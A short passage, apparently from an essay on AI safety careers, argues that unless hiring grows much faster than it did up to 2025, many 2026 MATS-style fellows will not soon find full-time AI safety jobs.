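Hiring may have sped up since 2025, and some new workers replace people who leave. Some fellows may also attend two programmes in the same year, and others already work in the field when they start. But MATS is one of the most prestigious programmes, so its alumni probably find jobs more easily than most fellows. Unless hiring has grown several times faster than it did up to 2025, many of the 2026 fellows will not find a full-time job in AI safety soon after they finish.
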